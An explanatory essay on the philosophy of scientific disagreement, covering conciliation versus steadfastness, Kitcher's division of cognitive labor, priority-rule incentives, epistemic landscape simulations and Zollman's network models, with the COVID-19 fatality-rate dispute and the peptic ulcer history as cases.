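# Steadfastness and Dissent in Research Communities

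## Why individual and group rationality seem to conflict in scientific disagreements

When two equally capable researchers study the same question and reach different answers, philosophers disagree about how they should respond. The most prominent view in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, is that both should become less confident. Many philosophers of science think instead that both may stay as confident as they were, and that a research community benefits when some members do so because it keeps testing more than one answer. The same reasoning has also been used to defend dissent, which means openly arguing for or pursuing a position that most of a research community rejects.

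Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, illustrate the conflict with a dispute between two epidemiologists in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Swedish expert* (2020), an interview released by the online magazine UnHerd on 17 April, Johan Giesecke, an adviser to the Swedish government, put the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, at about 0.1% and called an influential study from Imperial College London "not very good." Asked at a briefing by the policy institute Chatham House whether he meant that lockdowns had no evidence base, he answered, "That's what I'm saying." Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, replied to the UnHerd interview about a week later. UnHerd reported that he held to a British fatality rate of 0.8 to 0.9%, defended the lockdown as effective though unsustainable in the long run, and said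 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. The two men had started from roughly the same data, mainly from China and Italy, and neither changed his position.

Later evidence went against both Ferguson's and Giesecke's estimates of the fatality rate. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), an analysis of antibody surveys from dozens of countries, put the rate in mid-April 2020 at 1.57% in the United Kingdom (95% uncertainty interval 1.22 to 2.47%) and 1.31% in Sweden (0.75 to 2.49%). Ferguson's figure was a little over half the British estimate, and Giesecke's was too low by a factor of more than ten.

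The value of lockdowns has proved harder to settle. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concluded that the British lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives, and cited modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. But *The Swedish COVID-19 approach* (Björkman, Gisslén and colleagues, 2023) counts 158 excess deaths per 100,000 people in Sweden over 2020 to 2022, against 289 in the United Kingdom. In 2020 alone, though, Sweden had 85, compared with 3 in Norway, 2 in Denmark and 26 in Finland. Raw comparisons between countries cannot show what a lockdown would have done in Sweden. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* estimates this by comparing Sweden with a statistical stand-in built from other countries, and finds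 that a lockdown in spring 2020 would have greatly reduced the damage.

But a person can be wrong and still have been rational. The philosophical question is what each man should have done in April 2020 when he learned that the other disagreed.

### The case for conciliation

An *epistemic peer* is someone in an equally good position to judge the question in dispute. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. A forecaster who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. *Conciliation* means moving one's credence toward that of a disagreeing peer because of the disagreement. *Steadfastness* means keeping one's credence unchanged after learning that a peer disagrees. *Pursuit* means spending research effort on a theory or approach, whether or not one believes it, and *persistence in pursuit* means continuing with a line of research. At least in principle,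 a researcher can persist in pursuit while conciliating in belief.

The standard case for conciliation comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, the other that each owes $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is unusually tired, has drunk more than the other, or feels surer than usual. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence, because the disagreement is evidence that someone made a mistake and neither has any reason, apart from the disputed calculation itself, to think it was the other. He reaches a similar conclusion about two weather forecasters with equal track records who look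 at the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%.

### The puzzle of scientific disagreement

If that lesson carries over to science, Ferguson and Giesecke should each have revised his view. Yet philosophers of science often praise people who hold on to theirs. Cocchiaro and Trpin call this the puzzle of scientific disagreement: disagreement puts scientists under pressure both to change their minds and not to. They examine several ways to dissolve the puzzle and think that none works.

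One response to the apparent conflict is to deny that scientists have peers. If peers must share all their evidence, training and ability, hardly any two people qualify, and the restaurant example doesn't apply to scientists. Cocchiaro and Trpin reply that under so strict a definition nobody would have peers, even among friends and siblings. On the looser definition, two scientists can be peers even if they work quite differently, as do researchers at two leading primatology institutes, one in Germany and one in Kyoto, who set up experiments and interpret the results in different ways. Scientists also treat one another as peers in practice. For example, expert panels that judge grant proposals for the European Union often take the plain average of their members' scores. If two disagreeing scientists are unequal, one of them is in the worse position and presumably ought to defer, so denying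 that they are peers would not justify both in holding firm.

This seems right about the concept, but its application to the case is weaker. The diners had a long record of settled disagreements to show that they were equally good at sums, whereas Cocchiaro and Trpin infer from public credentials, such as training and publications, that the two epidemiologists were peers.

Scientists often have data that fit more than one theory, which philosophers call *underdetermination*, and this offers another possible way out of the conflict. In 1975 a group led by P. B. Price announced that it had found a magnetic monopole, an object with a north or a south pole but not both. Luis Alvarez and others at Berkeley rejected the claim. Sociologists who studied the controversy concluded that the data fitted both accounts equally well. When the evidence permits two opinions, a peer's disagreement need not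 mean that anyone has reasoned badly, so scientists might seem to be under no pressure to conciliate.

Cocchiaro and Trpin concede that Ferguson and Giesecke may both have held opinions that the evidence allowed. But their disagreement was still a sign of inaccuracy, because the fatality rate in one population at one time cannot be both 0.1% and 0.9%. At least one of them was far from the truth, and neither had neutral grounds for saying who. Christensen illustrates this with two doctors and a gravely ill patient. One doctor gives 65% credence to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment. The other, who weighs simplicity and fit with the data differently, gives it 35%. Christensen argues that it would be wrong for the first doctor to admit that the colleague's figure has just as much support and then order the treatment anyway.

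Cocchiaro and Trpin also reject the idea that a scientist may give a colleague's judgment less weight just because the colleague disagrees, since by that rule an undergraduate could dismiss two professors with Fields Medals. Ferguson's appeal to the majority is stronger, because many independent opinions do outweigh one. In April 2020, though, much of the relevant work existed only as unreviewed preprints, and the epidemiologists Ferguson knew of may have shared his assumptions. Even a real majority would have excused only Ferguson for keeping his view, not the scientists who disagreed with him.

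The needs of the group, by contrast, can favor holding firm. Joseph Priestley defended phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning materials released, against strong evidence, and many naturalists resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Cocchiaro and Trpin think such stubbornness has often helped science in the long run. Priestley is a weak example, since he was wrong and chemistry advanced without him. Better support comes from mathematical models, such as Philip Kitcher's model of how a community should divide its members among rival methods and Kevin Zollman's model of how a community can agree too soon.

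Cocchiaro and Trpin attribute the apparent conflict to two norms that belong to different levels. Conciliation concerns what one person should believe given the evidence, including a peer's opinion, while steadfastness serves the community over time. Because both norms apply at once, Cocchiaro and Trpin don't claim to have solved the puzzle, only to have found what makes one norm outweigh the other in a given dispute.

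The most important factor is whether anyone expects further evidence. Two friends who disagree over whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover will probably never learn more, so both should become less confident. Two teams with rival explanations of a rare disease can keep collecting data, and if they agree too early, they may agree on the wrong explanation. In April 2020, researchers could still gather evidence on the fatality rate. Giesecke predicted that mass antibody testing would show that at least half of the British and Swedish populations had already had the disease, and antibody surveys eventually produced the estimates that counted against his view.

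The case for steadfastness is also stronger when a problem is complex and competing theories may each contribute something. In an emergency, both delay and error can cost lives, and Cocchiaro and Trpin allow that either holding firm or conciliating may then be reasonable. They note that scientists' values, such as caution or a dislike of government intervention, affect who holds firm, but they leave open whether values can make holding firm rational. They conclude that both epidemiologists may very well have been rational to hold firm. They add that a steadfast scientist must still take a peer's opinion seriously as a sign of possible error and consider what would follow if governments acted on a mistaken view.

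The prospect of new data is an excellent reason to keep two research programs running. It is much less clearly a reason to stay 90% confident in the meantime, since a researcher who is 50% confident can collect the same data. The case for staying confident depends heavily on whether researchers at 50% would actually do so.

### Mill, Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend

The idea that inquiry needs people who hold out predates the literature on peer disagreement. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because human faculties are fallible, only open critical discussion can correct false or one-sided opinions and assure us that our true ones are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) counts him among the ancestors of the field for this reason. Mill's argument requires people who will present the other side, but they need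 not be hard to persuade.

For most of his career, Karl Popper held that scientists should try as hard as they can to overthrow their own theories. Yet in 1970 he wrote, "I have always stressed the need for some dogmatism," because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out where the power of their theories lies. Despite the word "always," Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, finds only two earlier places in Popper's published works where he suggested that dogmatism was needed. *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* objects that Popper never gave a measure of how much dogmatism is right.

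Thomas Kuhn thought scientists should be strongly committed to their theories. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described "normal science," in which researchers take the ruling framework for granted and solve puzzles within it. If an experiment fails, the failure discredits the scientist and not the theory. Kuhn defended this commitment as a strategy because he thought only long and loyal work with a theory reveals the serious problems where criticism is useful. The scientists he defended are mostly conformists, so his argument gives little support to a lone dissenter. Paul Feyerabend, who answered Kuhn in the same 1970 volume as Popper, wanted scientists to keep working on promising theories despite their difficulties and wanted rival theories to multiply at the same time.

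Rowbottom criticizes Popper and Kuhn for each asking how one scientist should behave and then prescribing the same behavior for everybody. A community can have some members who attack the ruling theory and others who develop it, and the remaining question is how many of each it should have.

### The argument for standing firm

Together these ideas suggest an argument from the good of the community to the conduct of the individual:

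1. Communities learn better when their members pursue rival approaches for long enough.
2. Members will do this only if some researchers stand firm in belief.
3. A benefit to the community gives the individual a reason to stand firm.
4. So researchers may, or even should, stand firm.

Premise 1 is a claim about how groups perform. Mathematical models, experiments with groups of people, and the history of science all bear on it, including cases in which prolonged dissent did damage. The words "long enough" matter because time spent on a failing approach could have gone to a better one.

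Premise 2 is about motivation, so the evidence for it has to come from how researchers behave. Kuhn seems to have thought that nobody would work on a framework's more esoteric puzzles without a rigid belief in the framework. Rowbottom doubts this. A scientist might solve such puzzles to earn a living, or to build the reputation that will later win a hearing for more radical ideas. A scientist can also follow the rule "do not give up a theory too quickly" without being dogmatic about any theory, or can *accept* a claim, which means using it as a premise in inquiry without having to believe it. If any of these is common enough to keep rival approaches going, premise 2 is false, and a community can maintain a variety of approaches while its members conciliate.

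Premise 3 depends on what can count as a reason for belief, so no experiment will decide it. Christensen accepts that some inquiries may go best when investigators have irrationally high confidence in a variety of pet hypotheses, but he denies that this makes their confidence any more rational. A grant offered on condition that one believes a theory is a motive for believing it, but it adds nothing to the evidence. Cocchiaro and Trpin are more forgiving. They suggest that a steadfast scientist may be at fault as an individual but excused by the good done to the community, though this excuse does not mean that the evidence supports the scientist's belief.

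Step 4 also does not follow from the premises. Even if some researchers must stand firm, it does not follow that any particular researcher should, and a field in which everybody stood firm could never reach agreement. A researcher would need grounds for thinking that they should be one of those who stand firm, for instance that nobody else is defending the neglected approach and that it has not yet been fully tested.

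## The division of cognitive labor

A research community's *division of cognitive labor* is how its researchers are divided among rival approaches to a problem. Some divisions give the community a better chance of finding the answer than others, and researchers who each choose their own approach may not produce a good division.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) introduces the problem with an imaginary episode from the history of chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, the evidence favors the phlogiston theory over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and switch to the new chemistry as soon as they hear the news. Kitcher thinks that a ruler who could assign chemists to theories would reject this arrangement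 and, because the evidence is so evenly balanced, would want some people working on each theory.

### Two methods and ten researchers

To make the problem precise, Kitcher turns from theories to methods, which are easier to calculate with. In his example, a fixed number of chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build physical models. Everybody agrees that X-rays are the more promising method.

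Each method has what later writers call a *success function*, the probability that the method will deliver the answer if *n* people work on it. The probability is zero when nobody uses the method, rises with each additional person, and levels off at a ceiling, which is the method's chance of working if labor were unlimited. In the simplest version, the function is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the ceiling and *k* measures how quickly the probability approaches it as people are added. Each additional person raises the probability by less than the one before.

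Suppose ten researchers choose between method A, which succeeds with probability 0.7(1 − 0.7^*n*) if *n* people use it, and method B, which succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7^*m*) if *m* people use it. Each new person adds 30% of the difference between the method's current probability of success and its maximum, which is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Exactly one of the methods can succeed, so the community's chance of finding the answer is the sum of the two probabilities.

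| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that A delivers | Chance that B delivers | Community's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.680 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.672 | 0.090 | 0.762 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.660 | 0.153 | 0.813 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.642 | 0.197 | 0.839 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.618 | 0.228 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.582 | 0.250 | 0.832 |

If all ten people choose A, the likelier method, the community succeeds with probability 0.680. The tenth person adds less than 0.01 to that probability, but would add 0.09 by starting work on B. Moving more people from A to B helps until six are on A and four are on B. Moving a fifth person to B would raise the chance of success through B by 0.022 but lower the chance through A by 0.035. The best split therefore cuts the chance of failure from 32% to about 15%.

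Kitcher derives a general formula for the best number of people on the better method, *n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*, where *N* is the size of the community and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the ceilings of the better and the worse method. For the ten researchers it gives 6.2, and the nearest whole number is the best split. The community should divide whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *kN*, which is more likely when the community is large, when the methods respond quickly to labor, or when their prospects are close. In this example, if A's and B's ceilings still add up to 1, B's must fall below about 4% before the community does best by putting everyone on A.

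But no individual in this example has a reason to work on B, as long as each person wants to use the method that works. Knowing what colleagues are doing doesn't change this. If nine people are already working on A, the tenth can join them, with a 0.680 chance of success, or work alone on B, with a 0.09 chance. Kitcher considers defining a rational scientist as one who does whatever is best for the community's chances. He rejects this as a trick of redefinition, since it replaces the usual idea of rationality with an altruistic one.

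Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. Their success functions are S-shaped, so the first few people achieve little, the next few achieve a lot, and the returns then tail off. He finds that when the community is too small to bring even one method to its maximum chance of success, everybody should work on the better one. A lone dissenter may contribute almost nothing to a neglected approach if it needs twenty people.

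Kitcher's version for rival theories also gives less support to pursuing unlikely ones. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that the leading theory and its rival are true, adding up to 1. A community that unites behind the true theory gains *u*₁, and one that unites behind the false theory loses the same amount. A divided community gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, if the true theory overcomes its current problems and its rival does not, and otherwise gains nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the true theory overcomes its problems when enough people work on it. If there are enough people to give both theories a full trial, dividing is better when *pu*₂ is greater than (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. For the chemists of 1787, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02*u*₁, so almost any prospect of settling the question justifies dividing. If the evidence favors one theory by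 0.9 to 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.8*u*₁, and the community should divide only if it is very likely to settle the question and would then gain nearly as much as if it had united behind the true theory.

### Believing one theory and pursuing another

The conflict between what is rational for the individual and what is good for the community seems to have an easy solution. All ten researchers could believe that A is the better method while four of them work on B. The good of the community depends on which methods they pursue, so their beliefs don't have to differ.

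Kitcher raises this suggestion but doubts that it works so simply. It requires one rule of rationality for belief and another for pursuit, and he asks what would justify the difference. Presumably, people should believe the better-supported theory because they want true beliefs. But if they want true beliefs, they should apparently work on that theory too, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more falsehoods. Kitcher thinks that working on the inferior theory begins to look rational only when we consider the researcher as a member of a community.

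His doubt is weaker than it may look. A scientist can work on a doubtful theory without believing what it implies, and may well end up refuting it, which is a way of learning something true. Researchers are also usually members of a community, and Kitcher distinguishes between intending to acquire as many true beliefs as possible personally and intending that the community end up with true theories. Someone with the communal aim has a reason to work on B while believing that A will probably win. Kitcher calls such people altruistically rational, and remarks that this ideal is even more bloodless than the one historians and sociologists had already criticized. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether enough scientists are like that.

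### How credit can divide the labor

Selfish scientists may do better than truth-seeking ones. Kitcher imagines a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

If all ten researchers are on A, each has a 6.8% chance of the prize. The first to switch to B has a 9% chance. A second person then gains slightly by following, since the chance rises from 7.5% to 7.7%. A third would see it fall from 8.2% to 6.6%, and stays put. The community settles at eight on A and two on B and succeeds with probability 0.813. Ambition has closed about four fifths of the gap between unanimity and the best split, although nobody was trying to help the community. (When methods respond quickly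 to labor, Kitcher finds that prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. That would mean seven and three here, but these methods respond too slowly for the approximation to be exact.)

Prize-seekers stop short of the best split because an equal share of the prize is a poor measure of what a person contributes. With six people on A and four on B, someone who moved from B to A would raise A's chance of success by only 2.5 percentage points, but would raise their own chance of winning the prize from 5.7% to 9.2%. Much of that gain comes at the expense of the six people already on A.

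Prizes can also fail completely when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose there are a hundred researchers, all using method A, and each method needs twenty to reach its ceiling, again 0.7 for A and 0.3 for the other. On Kitcher's S-shaped function, a researcher who switches to the other method alone has about a 0.2% chance of the prize, against 0.7% for staying, so everybody stays. If ten switch together, each has a 1.5% chance. Kitcher concludes that some local autocracy can help, because a laboratory director who changes direction takes the graduate students along.

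Michael Strevens applied this kind of reasoning to a real institution, the *priority rule*, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or nothing to anyone later. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that the rule distributes scientists over research programs in a way that benefits society, and that it suits cases in which a second success adds little to the first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, labels the two halves of this argument, which are that the winner takes all the credit and that the winner contributes all the benefit, because society gains little from learning the same thing twice. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains that such a rule gives scientists competing reasons to choose a project that is likely to succeed and to choose one with few competitors.

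Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg 2011) describes Marge as rewarding scientists according to how much they raise their own project's probability of success. The priority rule draws more scientists than Marge does to the project with the greater potential, and Strevens thinks this brings the community closer to the best distribution of labor.

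A change to the ten-researcher example shows how this can happen. Suppose A and B succeed or fail independently, so that both may work, and the later success is worthless. The best split is now seven people on A and three on B, which gives a 0.713 chance that at least one method works. Under Marge, six people choose A and four choose B because those on B also earn credit for successes that duplicate A's. The chance is then 0.705. If researchers lose this credit whenever the other method finishes first, and each method is equally likely to be first when both succeed, one person moves from B to A and the community reaches the best split.

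The improvement is less than one percentage point. In the original example, where exactly one method can succeed, no success is redundant, and rewarding contribution leads to a split of six and four with or without the penalty for finishing second. The large gain comes from having some reward that falls as more researchers join a project, and the choice of reward matters less, at least in this example.

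Romero objects that the winner often contributes much less than the argument assumes. Scientists establish priority by publishing, and the reviewers who approve a paper don't repeat its experiments. He cites a large project in psychology in which only about 39% of published findings held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The biotechnology firm Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11% of them, yet other scientists had cited the papers it couldn't reproduce about as often as the ones it could. Where first results are this unreliable, a second team that repeats the work does society a real service, but the priority rule gives it almost no reward. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider 2020) raises a different objection, that the way news of a discovery spreads through a community undermines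 the claim that the priority rule regulates who works on what.

These are good objections to the priority rule as it operates now, but they don't refute the case for dividing labor. Romero's arguably extends that case, since a community also has to divide its members between making discoveries and checking them.

### What researchers would need to know

The prize-seekers in these models know how many people are working on each method, and they know both success functions. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that real scientists seldom know either, and they used computer simulations to test how much this matters.

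Muldoon and Weisberg placed 500 simulated researchers on a surface where distance stands for difficulty of communication, and rewarded them according to Marge, a scheme based on each researcher's marginal contribution. Two projects had the same maximum probability of success and the same payoff, but the harder one needed more people. When the researchers could see everybody, most of them worked on the harder project, as they should have. Muldoon and Weisberg then shortened the distance over which researchers could see one another from about 24 units, which covers the whole surface, to one. At 12 units or less, a majority chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. A researcher who sees only a few colleagues thinks the easier project is short of people and overestimates what one more would add.

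Errors about the success functions did less damage. Muldoon and Weisberg gave each researcher a different belief about how easy the two projects were, with beliefs that were correct on average. The true easiness values were 0.02 and 0.03. When the beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.005, 1% of the researchers ended up on the wrong project, and 7% did when it was 0.02. A typical error was then as large as the smaller true value, so 7% seems low. The figure rose to nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty, and to about 17% in a community of 50. When the researchers had both mistaken beliefs and a restricted view, the two distortions sometimes partly canceled out.

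Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt, on conceptual grounds, that a project has an objective probability of success such as 0.7. Chemists who relied on phlogiston had no chance of discovering how chemical reactions work, and the biologists who thought that DNA carries heredity were right from the start. On this view, the intrinsic probability is always 0 or 1, and any figure in between reflects how much people are willing to bet. People will bet differently, especially on a new idea with no track record.

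Kitcher anticipated some of this, replying that philosophers routinely idealize scientists' rough judgments about evidence into exact probabilities, and that he is doing the same with their rough sense that too many or too few people are using a method. This defends the model as a simplification, but it doesn't show that real scientists with only a rough sense would end up near the best split, and the simulations suggest that they may not. Scientists also can't easily improve their information by treating the colleagues they know as a sample. Muldoon and Weisberg point out that people mostly know others who do similar work, and that the calculation requires the number of people on each project, while a sample gives only proportions.

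How much a community needs to know depends on what it is trying to decide. Somebody has to know the success functions fairly well to find the best split among ten researchers. But the community can see that the first person on B would be worth more than the tenth on A if it knows only that nobody is working on B, that B's prospects are not negligible, and that one person can make a start. Betting probabilities are good enough for this. The objection therefore weakens the claim that credit leads scientists to the best distribution more than the claim that unanimity is often a mistake.

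### Searching an epistemic landscape

The same two critics had already built a model in which researchers don't know in advance what will succeed. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represent a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory. A square's height is the significance of what a scientist would learn by taking that approach. Most of the grid is a flat plain of no significance, with two hills. Researchers start on the plain and discover the height of a square only by visiting it or by learning from others who have.

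Weisberg and Muldoon compared three rules for searching. "Controls" ignore everybody else and climb when they find a slope. "Followers" prefer neighboring squares that somebody has visited and found better than the one they are on. "Mavericks" prefer neighboring squares that nobody has visited. The mavericks seemed to do far better. After 200 rounds, 400 mavericks had visited 90% of the significant squares, while 400 followers had visited only 17% after 1,000 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share visited to 28%, which Weisberg and Muldoon attributed partly to the mavericks leading stuck followers to better ground. They reasoned that being a maverick probably takes more resources, and concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

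Much of this result, which favors dissenters, came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) inspected the code in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* and found that the controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. The followers' program used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than," so a follower on flat ground would move back and forth between two squares forever.

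When Alexander and colleagues corrected the errors, the ranking changed. In communities of 200, after 200 rounds, controls had visited 84% of the significant squares, mavericks 51% and followers 29%. Mavericks also no longer helped followers. A community of 100 followers covered 23% alone, and when 50 mavericks joined, the followers' own share fell to 21%. The total rose only because of the squares the mavericks visited. Alexander and colleagues also tried a "swarm" rule, borrowed from the study of animal groups, under which researchers steer by the positions and directions of those nearby. A community can evidently search well when all its members use the same rule, since 100 researchers using the version that mainly avoids crowding took a median of 37 rounds to find both peaks, compared with 54 for mavericks and 52 for followers.

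The effect of copying also depends on the shape of the landscape. Alexander and colleagues built more rugged landscapes, in which the value of each belief depends on which other beliefs a scientist holds. Copying a colleague's successful change of mind sped up progress considerably when those values followed a pattern, but made no difference to how well scientists did in the end when they followed none. Alexander and colleagues doubt that this type of model can ever establish the benefits of cognitive diversity, because nobody knows which kind of landscape a real field resembles.

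Other philosophers are more hopeful. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original result to implausible modeling choices and offers a landscape model in which a mixture of explorers and followers helps if scientists are reasonably flexible in choosing topics and well informed about work unlike their own. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of Cognitive Diversity in Science*, finds that diversity and learning from others help only when the problem is difficult enough.

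These results give little support to a general rule that science needs mavericks. A maverick's value depends on how the others search, how far they can see and how hard the problem is. Each modeler had to make assumptions about these factors without much evidence. The ten-researcher calculation does not depend on those assumptions, because it compares ways of assigning people to approaches they have already identified.

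### Varied pursuit without varied belief

Alexander and colleagues distinguish *epistemic coordination*, in which different people work on different projects, from *cognitive diversity*, in which they also have different ways of choosing their projects. The distinction bears directly on premise 2 of the argument for standing firm, the claim that a community will pursue rival approaches only if some of its members stand firm in belief. Kitcher's and Strevens's models involve only coordination. All ten researchers in the example, including those who work on B, agree that A's prospects are 0.7 and B's are 0.3. They all choose in the same way, but they choose different methods because a crowded method offers each newcomer less.

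Conciliation would do such a community no harm. Suppose six researchers start out 90% confident that A is the method that can work, and the other four only 40% confident. If they all stand firm and work on the method they think is more likely to work, six work on A and four on B, which is the best split. If they all conciliate to the average, everybody is 70% confident in A. Six and four is still the best split, and they reach it if the community rewards contribution. Standing firm produced the best split only because opinion happened to divide six to four. If nine of the ten had favored A at the start, standing firm would have put nine people on it.

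Kitcher allows that it may sometimes fall to a member of the community to pursue "(or even believe)" an inferior theory, and he names perseverance, personal investment and national loyalty among the traits that could bring a community closer to the best distribution. But his calculation requires only that some people work on B, whether or not they believe it. They could do so for credit, out of altruism or because a laboratory director told them to.

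So premise 2 is false of the researchers in Kitcher's model, though it could still be true of actual researchers. Kitcher's researchers choose a method once, and he assumes that someone using method B works just as well whatever they think of its chances. He also leaves out interim results, which network models of scientists include. A real researcher who gives an approach a 30% chance of success might work on it half-heartedly, or abandon it after the first failed experiment.

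## Transient diversity in networks of researchers

In *network models* of science, unlike in Kitcher's, researchers get results along the way and can change direction. The researchers are simulated, and a link between two of them means that they see each other's results. Zollman used such a model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) to argue that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's experiments. If everybody hears about an unlucky early result, they may all drop a good approach, leaving nobody to discover the mistake. The remedy is *transient diversity*, in which researchers pursue different approaches for long enough to test them and then come to agree.

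### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's main historical example, set out in 2010, is research on peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. By his account, bacteria and excess stomach acid were competing explanations from the 1870s on. Researchers reported spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans or other mammals at least four times before 1900, and reports of successful antibiotic treatment followed. The acid hypothesis also had successes, beginning in 1915 with antacids that relieved the symptoms.

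In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a leading American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He found no bacteria living there and concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. According to the usual account, researchers then dropped the bacterial hypothesis and spent the next decades trying to control stomach acid.

A few people carried on regardless. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began giving ulcer patients antibiotics in 1958, by all reports with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Australia, saw the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. He and his colleague Barry Marshall also struggled to get others to consider their work. Šešelja (2026), in *Scientific Disagreements*, recalls that the Gastroenterology Society of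 Australia rejected their conference abstract in 1983, when it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. In frustration, Marshall drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill, and treated himself with antibiotics. Other laboratories eventually repeated the findings, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Zollman thinks nobody in this story behaved unreasonably. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, while the reports against it were small. If acid had been the cause, we would praise the same doctors for ignoring Lykoudis. The failure belonged to the group. "Palmer's study was too influential," Zollman writes, and he suggests that the bacterial hypothesis might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the study or more of them had been too stubborn to believe it.

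Later work has undermined this version of events. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (2014), Šešelja and Straßer examined how Palmer had searched for bacteria. Microscopists stain tissue to make bacteria visible. Zollman writes that Palmer used a Gram stain, but Palmer actually used hematoxylin and eosin, which shows tissue structure very well but spiral bacteria poorly. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which was already routine in the 1950s for finding the spiral bacteria that cause syphilis. Freedberg and Barron had pointed out in 1940, in a paper Palmer cited, that his kind of stain was unsuitable.

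Šešelja and Straßer conclude that the study deserved much less weight than it got and that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing after 1954. They also draw the opposite lesson about communication. Information seems to have flowed poorly, since the people who needed the published warning about stains either did not see it or were not persuaded by it.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined whether there was much bacterial research for Palmer's study to stop. They collected English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and searched the text of 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while the string "acid" appeared in 145. In a wider search for papers that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria, they found 10 from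 the eleven years before Palmer's study and 13 from the eleven years that began with it. These numbers are very small, but they give no sign that Palmer's study caused a collapse in bacterial research.

Researchers had several other reasons to lose interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and nobody could repeat their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended that surgeons remove the source. Surgeons had also found that cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, treated ulcers well. The number of soldiers with ulcers rose sharply during the Second World War, which drew attention to stress. Many researchers had also come to think that ulcers have several causes at once, so they were not choosing between two hypotheses as Zollman describes.

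Radomski and colleagues searched only English-language papers in one database, and they leave open when the decline began. Still, theirs is the only systematic count, and the claim about Palmer's influence previously had no evidence behind it. They also doubt that philosophers will easily find a replacement for the case. A replacement would need a community that pursued the better hypothesis and then gave it up because misleading results spread widely, not because of dogmatism or bias. Misleading results more often start a controversy, which keeps both sides working. A widely read mistake also has more potential critics.

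The ulcer case still illustrates well what a community loses when almost nobody works on an approach. Palmer's method had a flaw that was already known, but it went unchallenged for decades, plausibly because so few people had any reason to check. But the case does not support the idea that doctors would have done better by communicating less.

### Learning from slot machines

That idea therefore depends on Zollman's model, which is a *bandit model*. The name comes from "one-armed bandit," an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks worse costs money now, but that machine may turn out to be the better one. A doctor choosing between treatments has the same problem. So does a researcher choosing between approaches, if only the people who use an approach find out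 how well it works.

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal extended the problem in 1998 to many gamblers who can see one another's results. One of their examples is a farmer who has grown the same crop for years, knows its yield, and hears of a new seed that might do better or worse. In their model, everyone chooses whichever option looks better at the moment, then uses their own and their neighbors' results to revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

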